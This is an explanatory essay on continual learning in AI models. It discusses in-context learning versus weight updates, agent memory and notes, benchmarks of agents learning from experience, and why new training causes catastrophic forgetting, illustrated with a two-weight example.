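In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Patel in an interview that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this a fundamental problem. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expected the second student to have the better career, and thought models were like an even more extreme version of the first. He noted that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours.

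The ARC-AGI-3 results of 2026 count against a broad version of this claim. In games new to both, the best models needed less experience than the typical successful person. But Sutskever was talking largely about training, and a model can learn efficiently in its context window while learning very inefficiently in its weights. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on statements such as "A is the composer of B". The models then usually failed to answer "Who composed B?", though they could answer it when the statement was in the context window. *Position* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which in-context learning generalized better from a few examples than changing the weights did.

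Training also uses far more data than a person gets. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 3,000 times the perhaps 100 million words a child hears by age 13. Brown and colleagues noted in 2020 that although GPT-3 learned new tasks from few examples, it had trained on much more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

A common reply is that people don't really learn from a few examples either. The teenager in the car has spent sixteen years watching objects move, and has a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Pretraining gives a model an equivalent background, so ten hours of driving lessons should be compared with a few examples in the context window. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an interview with Patel in October 2025. He gave the example of a zebra, which can run within minutes of birth.

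Experiments support the idea that people learn new tasks quickly partly because they draw on earlier experience. Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, gave people a simple platform game and versions with the same rules but altered graphics, in which ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked like what they were. Players took much longer when they couldn't use their everyday knowledge.

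Evolution is a weaker explanation for skills that appeared recently. Sutskever accepted that it may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but people are also good at learning mathematics and programming, which our distant ancestors never did. He took this as a sign that people simply have a better way of learning. But new skills may reuse old abilities. Stanislas Dehaene, for example, has argued that reading takes over brain circuits that evolved for recognizing objects.

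The size of the genome also limits the comparison with pretraining. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, which would take up roughly 750 megabytes on a computer, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes. People therefore cannot inherit anything like a trained network's store of facts. They must inherit something more compact, such as the brain's basic wiring, its drives and its rules for learning. If people learn efficiently because of those rules, Sutskever is right about the difference, and evolution explains where it came from.

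For an employer, it doesn't matter much where the difference comes from. A model that has already read a thousand style guides may need very few corrections to learn a magazine's rules. The model is at a disadvantage when the job is unlike anything in its training. ARC-AGI-3 tests this only in part. ARC Prize says the results are not proof of AGI, since the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most work. Outsiders also can't tell how much a model was trained on similar games, so they can't calculate the denominator of Chollet's formula.

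### When the game ends

A model that finishes a game and restarts it with an empty context window and no notes has to rediscover the rules, just as the temporary matrix W in the worked example disappears with the examples. A person would probably remember at least some of the rules, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't have players replay a game they have finished, so remembering the rules afterward doesn't improve the score of either the person or the model.

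*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists learning and memory as separate abilities in Google DeepMind's framework for testing AI, and finds large gaps in the existing tests of learning. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that a model can learn a new task within a session, but not that it can use what it learned days later, which takes a series of related tasks to test.

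## How far can long context and written notes replace learning?

A model with frozen weights can use last week's experience only if a record of it is in the context window. The record gets there through the harness, the program that runs the model, gives it tools and controls what enters its context at each step. Hou and colleagues find that research on continual learning has been shifting from changing the weights to changing the harness. For example, agents that once had a fixed set of tools may now write new ones and keep them for later tasks.

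### From one session to the next

The simplest method is to keep everything in context. A coding agent adds each command, file and error message to its context window, and with room for a million tokens it may work for hours before the window fills. The harness then usually has the model summarize the session, deletes the older material and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction. This may shrink hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few thousand, and the agent loses any details missing from the summary unless the harness has also saved the full record.

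An instruction file lasts beyond the session. Coding agents commonly use a text file called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which might include where the tests are and which database not to edit. The harness puts the whole file into the context window whenever the agent starts, whatever the task, so a long file wastes space there.

Skill files reduce the context wasted on irrelevant instructions. Each file contains instructions for one kind of job, such as preparing the monthly accounts, and sometimes a script that the agent can run. At the start of a session, the model sees only the name and a short description of each skill, and it opens the full file if the description fits the task. An agent can therefore have many skills without filling its context window.

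A system can store old conversations and other records and search them later. In the usual form of retrieval, a neural network turns each stored passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system converts the current request the same way and copies the passages with the closest embeddings, perhaps the top ten, into the context window. Agents can also search files by keyword.

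### What can happen to one correction

Suppose that an assistant shortens a magazine caption by cutting the photographer's name. The editor restores it and explains that the magazine's contract with a picture agency requires a credit on agency photos, though staff photos don't need one. The correction can go wrong at many points:

1. The editor restores the name in the page-layout program and explains nothing to the assistant, so the correction never enters the context window.
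2. The editor does explain, but the session runs long. When the model summarizes it, it writes "keep photo credits" and leaves out the contract and the exception.
3. At the end of the session the model saves no note, or it saves the wrong lesson, such as "the editor prefers long captions".
4. The model saves a good note among 4,000 others. On Friday the editor asks for "a tighter picture page", and the note comes 14th in a search that returns ten.
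5. The search finds the note, but another instruction limits captions to 20 words, and the model follows that one.
6. The model applies the note too widely and adds credits to staff photos.
7. In June the magazine changes agencies and nobody updates the note.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* uses the term "functional forgetting" for cases like the failed search, where a note still exists but ranks too low for the system to find it. The paper divides the process into four gates: the record survives, the system can find it, the model uses it, and the result improves. Even a correction that passed each gate 90% of the time would pass all four only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Many tests of AI memory check only whether a system can recall a fact, which leaves out the last two gates.

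A wrong note can be worse than a missing one. If the assistant forgets an editor's correction, the editor has to repeat it. But if it wrongly saves "the editor prefers long captions", it may make the same mistake in every session until somebody finds the note.

### The case that context is enough

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, became more optimistic about continual learning in February 2026 after using two new coding agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. When he asked Opus 4.6 for something complicated, it searched his earlier projects for similar problems. In his account, it would find that a dataset in an unrelated project two months earlier had needed a non-obvious processing step before a certain tool could use it, and add that step to the new plan. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that an engineer might learn such things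 over weeks or months of work, and that he struggled to see why this was not learning on the job.

Ball didn't compare the agent with one that had no access to the old projects, so we can't tell how much they helped. But he does describe a lesson from one job improving another with no change to the weights. The same post quotes Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. Andon Labs said Opus 4.6 was the first model it had seen use its memory intelligently, by checking its notes to see which suppliers had been good.

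Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in August 2025 that continual learning, as Patel described it, was "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Hardly anyone had collected the records of their job in a form that a model could read. By GPT-5 Pro's estimate, everything published on Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in one large context window. Lambert thought a model given every post, labeled by topic and performance, could easily make useful suggestions. This is a direct answer to Patel's complaint about his podcast tools. Lambert expected models to manage context better in 2026, and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

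Some advocates call this approach "prosaic continual learning", because it needs no theoretical breakthrough. The agent keeps short notes permanently in its context window and puts longer documentation in files that it can open when necessary. Suppose that a model has a window of one million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the other half lasts 50 days:

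500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50

If most notes are one-line pointers to files, and they total 1,000 tokens a day, they take 500 days to fill 500,000 tokens of context. By then the developer has probably released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. People can't work like this. They can hold only a few items in mind at a time, so they need lasting changes in the brain to remember a day's work.

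Zvi Mowshowitz's main argument also relies on frequent new models, because a company that trained its own lessons into a model's weights would have to repeat the work every few months or stay one version behind. In February 2026 he expected skills and context to be good enough, and he expected this to be clear within the year. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes about AI, argued that month that "In-context learning is (almost) all you need". Since attention already works somewhat like a change to the weights, he saw little extra benefit in actually changing them as long as companies kept releasing smarter models.

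Notes work badly when a model doesn't know what to write. It has to work out which parts of its knowledge came from the session, and what a fresh copy of itself would need to hear. Letta, a company that sells software for agents with memory, wrote in June 2026 that models were excellent at using context but did not reliably create notes that would help with later tasks. The advocates' answer is to train this ability by reinforcement learning. After a task, the model writes its notes, and new copies of the model use them on further tasks. The reward could be:

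reward = average score on the later tasks − λ × length of the notes

Here λ sets the penalty for each extra token. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the original, so that useful notes earn a reward. A few would be unrelated, so that the model learns to ignore notes that don't apply. The proposal is still a sketch, but it addresses the weakness Liu found in agents' summaries.

### Why text is convenient

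If the assistant misunderstands a rule about photo credits, the editor can open its notes, see the mistake and correct it. If the lesson were in the weights, the developer would have to find the mistake by testing the model, and could not simply delete it. Letta adds that a company can save every version of its notes and return to an earlier one if an update makes the agent worse. Weights could in principle be saved the same way, but storing a full copy of a large model after every lesson is impractical.

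Text can also preserve the reason for a correction. A note can record exactly what was wrong with the caption and when the rule applies. In reinforcement learning, the editor's remark about the contract might become a single low score for the caption, and the model would have to infer the problem.

Notes are also easier to move between models. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that what a model learns by changing its weights is hard to carry over to the next model. A text file will work with a new version or another company's model, though a different model may interpret some notes differently. Dorovatas and colleagues write that stored keys and values are much harder to share, because only the model that produced them can readily use them.

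### What context costs

To write each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so the computer keeps them in memory. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, they take up about 128 kilobytes per token, so a user with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 16 gigabytes. A graphics processor with 80 gigabytes, 16 of which hold the model itself, has room for about four such users, or about 500 with 1,000 tokens each. A 2025 presentation at the ASAP Seminar reported that the total output of a Llama model of this size on one processor fell from 10,000 tokens per second to 130 when each user's context grew from 1,000 tokens to 128,000.

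Newer hardware has more memory, and providers can save the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. But if an employee reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, a million-token window would fill up in 25 days, and three years would take nearly 44 million tokens.

Models also make more mistakes as the context grows. Mowshowitz's post reports scores for Opus 4.6 on a test that hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. The model scored 93% with 256,000 tokens and 76% with a million. Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier, scored 18% with a million, so progress was fast. But finding one item is easier than combining many. Opus 4.6 scored 39% at a million tokens on the harder kind of question in a test that requires tracing connections through a large network described in the text. Workplace knowledge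 often resembles that network, since changing one supplier may affect a contract, a delivery schedule and a customer.

Retrieval keeps the context short, but the system has to choose the right notes. Dorovatas and colleagues point out that small differences in wording can change what a search finds.

### Skills that are hard to write down

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. She may be very good at this without being able to explain how. A newcomer who read the note "macrophages have irregular edges" would not become as good as she is. The lab could save a hundred labeled pictures and show them to the model each time, which might work well for this task. But pictures use a lot of context, and someone would have to do the same for every small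 skill the lab's staff pick up without noticing.

Some things can't be known until somebody does the work. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) observes that nobody can learn from releasing a feature before releasing it. This gives good reason to doubt that a perfect set of instructions could prepare an agent for a job. But it isn't a reason to prefer updating a model's weights over giving it written notes, because a model that updates its weights would also have to wait for the release.

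People also benefit from experiences they can barely recall. In NVIDIA's example, you have probably forgotten the lecturer's first word in your first machine learning lecture, but you may still use what you learned. Notes do almost the opposite, preserving exact words without changing how the model reads the next problem. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) describes how a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may also understand the earlier ones better. Lampinen thinks language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning, and he doubts that notes alone can fix it, since no context window can hold an unlimited number of them.

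### Notes first, weights later

Dorovatas and colleagues propose using both kinds of learning. Their design has a core model, a working memory for the current task and a long-term memory that outlasts it. While the agent works, the system brings relevant records from long-term memory into working memory, and afterwards saves useful new experience. In quiet periods it reviews what it has saved and trains some of it into the core model. It can then compress or delete records it no longer needs. The core model's weights change only occasionally, after a lot of experience has accumulated, which should reduce the risk of damaging older abilities.

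After a year, the editor's assistant might have 500 corrected captions in long-term memory. Training on them could help the model match the editor's taste, even for kinds of pictures that no note describes. The rule about agency credits should stay in a note, because the contract may change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* similarly describes weights as most suitable for knowledge that is stable, well tested and often used. Rereading notes also takes computation. An agent that reads a 5,000-token instruction file in each of 1,000 sessions processes five million tokens, while it could use a lesson in its weights without reading anything.

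The design resembles an influential theory of human memory that McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly published in 1995. In their theory, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly records individual experiences. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. Learning a new experience all at once might overwrite older knowledge in the neocortex, so the hippocampus replays recent experiences, often during sleep, and the neocortex learns them gradually, mixed with others. In the AI design, long-term memory corresponds to the hippocampus and the weights correspond to the neocortex.

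Henry Molaison lost much of his hippocampus in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. He could still hold a conversation and remember much of his earlier life, but he formed almost no new lasting memories of events, much like a chatbot without notes. Yet when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over three days, though he didn't remember having practiced. People can therefore learn some skills without first storing them as memories of events. If the same is true of AI, a system that learns only by writing notes may miss some skills it could gain through practice.

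*Position*, in which Dorovatas and colleagues set out their design, argues for building such a system but does not test one. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) offers some experimental support. Its method puts lessons about a task into the model's context, where they can change quickly, while reinforcement learning changes the weights more slowly. On reasoning tasks, this needed as little as a third of the data that reinforcement learning alone did. The model's behavior also changed up to 70% less by a standard measure, and the model forgot less.

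Several people who favor notes also expect models to eventually store what they learn in their weights. Letta predicts that agents will move lessons from text into weights to save money and personalize the model further. Hammond expects developers to find ways to turn a session's stored keys and values into a small change to the weights, which they could test before the next session. So they disagree with Patel partly about how much AI can do before that happens.

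A combined system would need rules for when its notes and weights conflict. If the magazine's new agency doesn't require credits, the editor can delete the note in seconds, but a model that has learned the habit in its weights may keep adding credits. Lampinen also thinks separate systems for notes and weights may be the wrong design. In the brain, connections between neurons change over periods ranging from milliseconds to a lifetime, and memories of events can matter within a minute or after decades. If efficient learning depends on these processes constantly working together, an occasional transfer from notes to weights won't be enough.

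## Do AI agents improve with experience?

If notes and long context can substitute for learning, an agent's tenth job for an employer should go better than it would have without the first nine. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, can't show whether it does, because the tester erases the agent's experience after each problem. In an August 2026 talk, published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Parth Asawa of UC Berkeley compared this to watching a person do one thing after another while pretending they forget everything in between.

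Asawa also explained that testers can't just stop erasing, because benchmark writers choose problems that are independent of one another. Solving the first problem in a mathematics exam does little to help with the second, so an agent that didn't improve might be a poor learner or might have had nothing to learn. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize tests that put tasks in a row with little analysis of how they are related. Their own test uses sequences in coding, research and language reasoning, with controlled connections between the tasks.

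### How to measure gain

Even when the problems are related, a score may rise only because the later ones were easier, and it may be high because the model was already good. The editor measured the gain by running Friday's session with and without Monday's experience, which rules out both explanations. For a sequence of problems, the run without experience resets the model before every problem.

Suppose two models answer questions about an unfamiliar company database. Each can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores the fraction of those queries the model didn't use. The stronger model uses 5 queries at first and 4 once it has experience with the database, while the weaker one goes from 11 to 6.

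| | Fresh start | With experience | Gain | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 20% |
| Weaker model | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 45% |

The stronger model is still the better one to employ, but the weaker model learned more. The last column allows for the fact that a good model has less room to improve:

normalized gain = (score with experience − fresh score) ÷ (maximum score − fresh score)

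In this example, the gain equals the fraction of queries that experience made unnecessary: one in five for the stronger model and five in eleven for the weaker one. A bad system can still have a high gain if it starts from a very poor score, so Asawa recommends looking at gain, score and cost together.

### A quarter of what there was to learn

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures gain on 301 problems in six domains. The problems in each domain share a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training. In one domain, for example, a company's database has cryptic column names and stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the company changes the database, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Two or three experts in each domain checked that the work was realistic and that experience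 should help.

The system with the highest score was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context window. Its average normalized gain was 25.4%, but the published totals imply very different gains in the six domains:

| Domain | Problems | What an agent can learn | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | 12 | How demand grows at three furniture stores, from one store's data at a time | 71% |
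| Database questions | 40 | What the columns mean and how the tables differ | 25% |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | 24% |
| Bug fixes | 19 | Where things are in two software projects | 23% |
| Disease survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five differently coded studies | 7% |
| Poker | 120 | The habits of three opponents that follow fixed rules | 3% |

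Without the sales forecasts, the average would be only 16%. A forecaster who sees only the past year of one store's sales can hardly estimate growth, so keeping the earlier data gives a large advantage. In poker, the model won about 317 big blinds (the game's standard bet) over 120 hands without remembering any of them, and memory added just 23.

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. The simplest kind of memory was in-context learning, which keeps the full history. With the "notepad", the model maintains its own notes and sees them at every step. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE updates a playbook after every problem. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex keep one long conversation and compact it when necessary. The table shows the results for the two models they tested with several kinds of memory. A score of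 0% means doing as well as GPT-5.4 from a fresh start, and 100% is the maximum.

| Model | Memory | Score | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
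| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |

ACE cost more than three times as much as keeping the full history and produced less than half the gain. In radio monitoring, GPT-5.4 scored 46 out of 90 with its full history but about 20 with ACE, no better than starting fresh each time. Mem0 did much better, with an average gain indistinguishable from that of the full history.

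### Why more elaborate memory did worse

Asawa's tentative explanation is that an agent that turns its experience into notes may become too confident in them and less able to revise its conclusions. The extra processing can also fill the context with irrelevant material. Notes may leave out details that become useful later, as they did in Liu's chains of agents.

But notes weren't always worse. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad produced the best sales forecasts of any system, but in poker it cut winnings from 317 big blinds to 115. The growth rates stay the same throughout the sales task, so a correct note remains correct. The poker opponent changes four times, and following advice for beating a player who never folds may lose chips against one who folds often.

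The researchers also separated the gain on the first problem after such a change from the gain on later problems. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from before a change but adapted less well to new information. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing, so nearly all its gain came from adapting to the current situation. Full history therefore did best on average partly because the tests gave agents time to adapt after each change.

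The agents' reasoning shows how they went wrong. In one sales task, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for king-size beds in New York, so it predicted about 228 sales a year for five years with no growth. When that forecast scored slightly worse, it predicted growth of about 16% a year, reaching 580. It had several years of evidence about New York but reacted mainly to the latest result.

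In the disease task, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, 28 of which it could judge only from earlier studies. It had seen those studies and still had the information, but didn't recognize its relevance. It decided the groups belonged to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate.

These results describe models from the first half of 2026. In late November, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the original 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, has also revised some figures, which weakens the case against dedicated memory. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code now ties with full history at a gain of 24.1%, and with GPT-5.4, Mem0 is ahead by 22.4% to 18.9%. Human scores aren't available yet, so nobody can say whether a gain of 25% is poor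 by human standards.

### Experience saves time more reliably than it improves results

A test of AI research published in November included newer models. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes per problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while another started fresh each time. The problems in a sequence were related, such as forecasting electricity use at different sites, but the solution to one would not solve the next.

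Experience made every agent faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced copies led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the fresh copies had narrowed the gap to 1.2 points. Much of the early lead came from producing a working solution sooner. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, produced one about nine minutes earlier with experience.

Claude Opus 5, the stronger model, gained less from experience than Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5's final score was 79.9 from a fresh start and 0.9 points lower with experience, while Sonnet 4.6's rose from 70.3 to 77.9. Opus 5 may already have known most of what it could learn from the earlier problems. But the researchers ran most comparisons only once, and when they repeated one three times, the change in final score varied by up to 0.75 points, so Opus 5's small loss could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6's median gain was 1.3 points,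 so a few large improvements account for much of its average gain.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the lessons mattered. Before each energy-forecasting problem, they gave a fresh agent cards on which earlier agents had recorded their findings, the supporting evidence and when the advice applied. Other agents received cards from an unrelated set of problems. The relevant cards changed how the agents began and searched, but they didn't consistently produce better final forecasts than the unrelated ones. In one case, very specific advice led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

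*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found similar savings and dangers when agents worked through up to 40 ordinary benchmark problems in one session. People use agents this way whether or not the tasks are related. The agents wrote 20% to 60% less output than they did from a fresh start. Average accuracy hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it fell by 5.9 percentage points for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Most models also became less consistent from run to run.

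One agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 of a user's contacts, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether any were missing. Across the three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The comparison doesn't prove the scripts caused the failures, but it shows how an agent can carry an unnoticed mistake from one task into later ones.

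Froger and colleagues also found that keeping more history can hurt, although keeping all of it worked well in Continual Learning Bench. When they let the software sessions grow to as much as 900,000 tokens before summarizing, all three models did worse than with a 200,000-token window. Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points below its fresh-start accuracy, and DeepSeek scored 15.1 points below its own. A full history seems to help when it is fairly short and closely related to the next problem, while a very long record of separate jobs contains more that can confuse the model.

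Training can reduce the accuracy that models lose in long sessions. Froger and colleagues trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, with reinforcement learning in the middle of long sessions. They rewarded its work on each task based on how well it did on that task and the ones that followed. Advocates of notes have proposed a similar way to train models to write them. On software problems, which weren't part of the training, the model's accuracy was 6.0 points lower in a long session than from a fresh start. The difference was 21.9 points when the model was instead trained with reinforcement learning on isolated tasks from the same kind of data.

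### When falling scores don't mean a failure to learn

*Continual Learning Exam*, released in October 2026, comes closer to professional work. More than 50 experts wrote 120 tasks of five levels each. One task covers an engineer's work maintaining an old processor design. The agent lists the bugs that later versions fixed, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, prepares a security review and writes to customers about chips they have already bought. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and its memory carries over from task to task.

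The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. When the examiners told agents what kind of mistake they had made and allowed a second attempt, it passed 47.7% and completed 28 of the 120 tasks. Sonnet 5 improved more, from 27.0% to 40.2%. Scores also depended on the harness. Even with a second attempt, six models averaged 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw.

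With a second attempt, Opus 5 passed the first level of 86% of tasks but the fifth level of only 23%. Most of the drop comes from the rule that failing a level ends the task. Among the tasks still running at each level, Opus 5 passed 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. These figures can't show whether it was learning, because later levels have more requirements while the tasks that reach them are the ones that suit the model best.

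The exam has no reset version for comparison, and its developers acknowledge that they would need one to measure how much an agent's retained knowledge helped. Its grading is also strict, since a submission has to meet all of the roughly 27 requirements in a level. The automatic grader agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual requirements, which means nearly one disagreement per level on average, so some good submissions may have failed because of the grader.

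*Continual Learning Exam* is better evidence about whether agents can finish a long series of connected jobs than about how much they learn from it. *ContinualSkillBench* tests whether agents do better when they work through linked subtasks in order, using 100 subtasks in each of five domains. They generally did, but the benefit varied greatly between models and domains.

### Learning by playing again

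The clearest sign of progress during 2026 comes from Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which tests agents on a board game. An agent explores a wilderness and tries to achieve 21 objectives that it must discover for itself. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough, and can take dozens of playthroughs to master. An agent plays the opening part ten times, can keep notes, and is scored on the better of its last two playthroughs.

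To measure learning, Epoch AI also runs the same model with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as high as it can immediately. The learning score is the difference between the two results. It's similar to the gain, although an agent can still learn a little during two playthroughs.

In July 2026, learning scores were around zero or negative, so eight extra playthroughs brought no measurable benefit. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two or three more. Epoch AI attributes the improvement to better notes, so the weak notepad results from Continual Learning Bench may no longer hold for the newest models.

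Epoch AI paid 15 people to learn the game under similar conditions, for up to 60 hours each, and 13 of them finished. After GPT-6 Astra came out, the best models' average scores passed the median person's, and they occasionally matched the top human players. But a model can have a high score and a low learning score if it plays well from the beginning. Models' and people's learning scores aren't directly comparable, because Epoch AI measured people's improvement from their own first two playthroughs.

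GPT-6 Astra's results first jumped because it exploited a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card to measure broader learning. A good learner should arguably find such tricks, but allowing this one makes the score depend heavily on a single discovery.

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant stories. It recommended requiring agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it is testing. ARC Prize defends its standard set-up in a similar way. Other harness settings also affected scores. When the harness summarized the agent's history earlier, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

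### Two weeks on one problem

People had a clearer advantage in a programming contest from 2022. Contestants had two weeks to write a program that scores as many points as possible by drawing rectangles on a grid of dots. There is no known best solution, so they could keep improving their programs. In 2026, researchers gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent had five separate 24-hour runs, in which it could submit programs, see the scores and try again.

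The agents improved quickly for a few hours and leveled off by the end of the day, although a single run could use up to 100 million tokens. The leading contestants improved more slowly at first but kept improving for days and finished far ahead.

The researchers then asked whether the agents were learning from their attempts or just making many of them. Imagine a player who learns nothing and whose every attempt is an independent draw from the same range of scores. With 20 attempts, this player would beat an identical player with 10 attempts two times out of three, because the best of all 30 attempts is equally likely to be any one of them:

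probability of winning = 20 ÷ (20 + 10) = 2/3

By the end of the 24 hours, extra time was helping the agents less than it would help this player. Over longer periods, extra time helped the leading contestants more, which suggests that they were finding better approaches as they went.

However, the researchers chose the human contestants from the top of the final ranking. People who improved late were more likely to finish near the top, so the comparison exaggerates how steadily a typical contestant improves. The experiment also covers only one problem, and the agents were never tested beyond the first day. Both models are now several generations old. The experiment is good evidence that these agents ran out of useful ideas within a day, but it doesn't show whether they could have used the experience on another problem.

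### From a few hours to a year in the job

Most of these tests are short compared with a job. Qin and colleagues' longest sequence took each agent two and a half hours. *MetaClaw* (2026) simulates 44 workdays, but each of the first 30 "days" has only 10 to 15 questions. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for embodied agents, allows two practice tasks before each harder one. Asawa points out that people keep learning through hundreds or thousands of tasks, and he doesn't know whether plain in-context learning would get worse over that many. Froger and colleagues' results with very long histories suggest that it might. But in Qin and colleagues' artificial problems, four of the five agents benefited more from experience later in the sequence, so short tests may also miss benefits that take longer to appear.

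Feedback is usually better in tests than at work. The sales agents received an accurate score after every forecast. At work, an editor may correct a page without saying why, and a manager may not learn until the next year that a decision was wrong. In the disease task, where agents never saw their scores and had to learn from patterns across the studies, the leading system captured only 7% of the possible gain.

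These tests also provide little evidence about whether models can learn by changing their weights, because every system in Continual Learning Bench and *Continual Learning Exam* used a frozen model, as did the agents in Qin and colleagues' experiments. Asawa expects another year or two of easy improvements from better context and memory, but he thinks lasting progress will require models that change their weights. He suggests training new models from scratch to be good learners, because the weights of existing models may not adapt well to continual learning.

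## Why does new training damage what a model already knows?

If lasting progress requires models that change their weights, as Asawa expects, developers have to deal with catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to a number, then to add two. As it learned to add two, it quickly forgot how to add one, which doesn't happen to children. Language models with billions of weights can still forget in this way, and a model with only two weights is enough to explain why.

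### A model with two weights

The model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 0. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. The model first answers 0, which is too low, so gradient descent raises both weights. They rise equally because both inputs are 1. Training ends with both weights at 1, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.

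In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. The model answers 1, so training has to raise the answer by 2. Since the second input is 0, w₂ has no effect on the answer and its gradient is zero. Training therefore changes only w₁ and ends at (3, 1). The model now gets B right, but its answer to A is 3 + 1 = 4, which is off by 2, the same size of error as before any training.

The model had enough capacity for both tasks. Weights of (3, −1) solve A, because 3 − 1 = 2, and they solve B, because w₂ doesn't matter there. But for the same reason, gradient descent on B's data doesn't lower w₂. The harmful solution is also closer to the old weights than the one that solves both tasks, at a distance of 2 instead of about 2.8, so keeping the changes small doesn't protect old knowledge.

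In a large network, each weight contributes to a huge number of answers. Training on a magazine's house style may change weights that the model also uses to translate French contracts, and nothing in the magazine's articles would reveal the damage.

### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. With A's example included, the loss becomes:

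½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + ½(w₁ − 3)²

Suppose training starts from (1, 1) with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step raises only w₁, as before, giving (2, 1). A's answer is now 3, so A's example pushes both weights down while B's pushes w₁ up. The next two steps lead to (2, 0.5) and (2.25, 0.25), and training eventually settles at (3, −1).

Replay requires old data, which a company may have deleted or never had. A language model can generate a substitute itself, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They taught a model with two million weights to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and do a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. In another run, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the old tasks. Training on these along with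 the new examples eliminated the forgetting.

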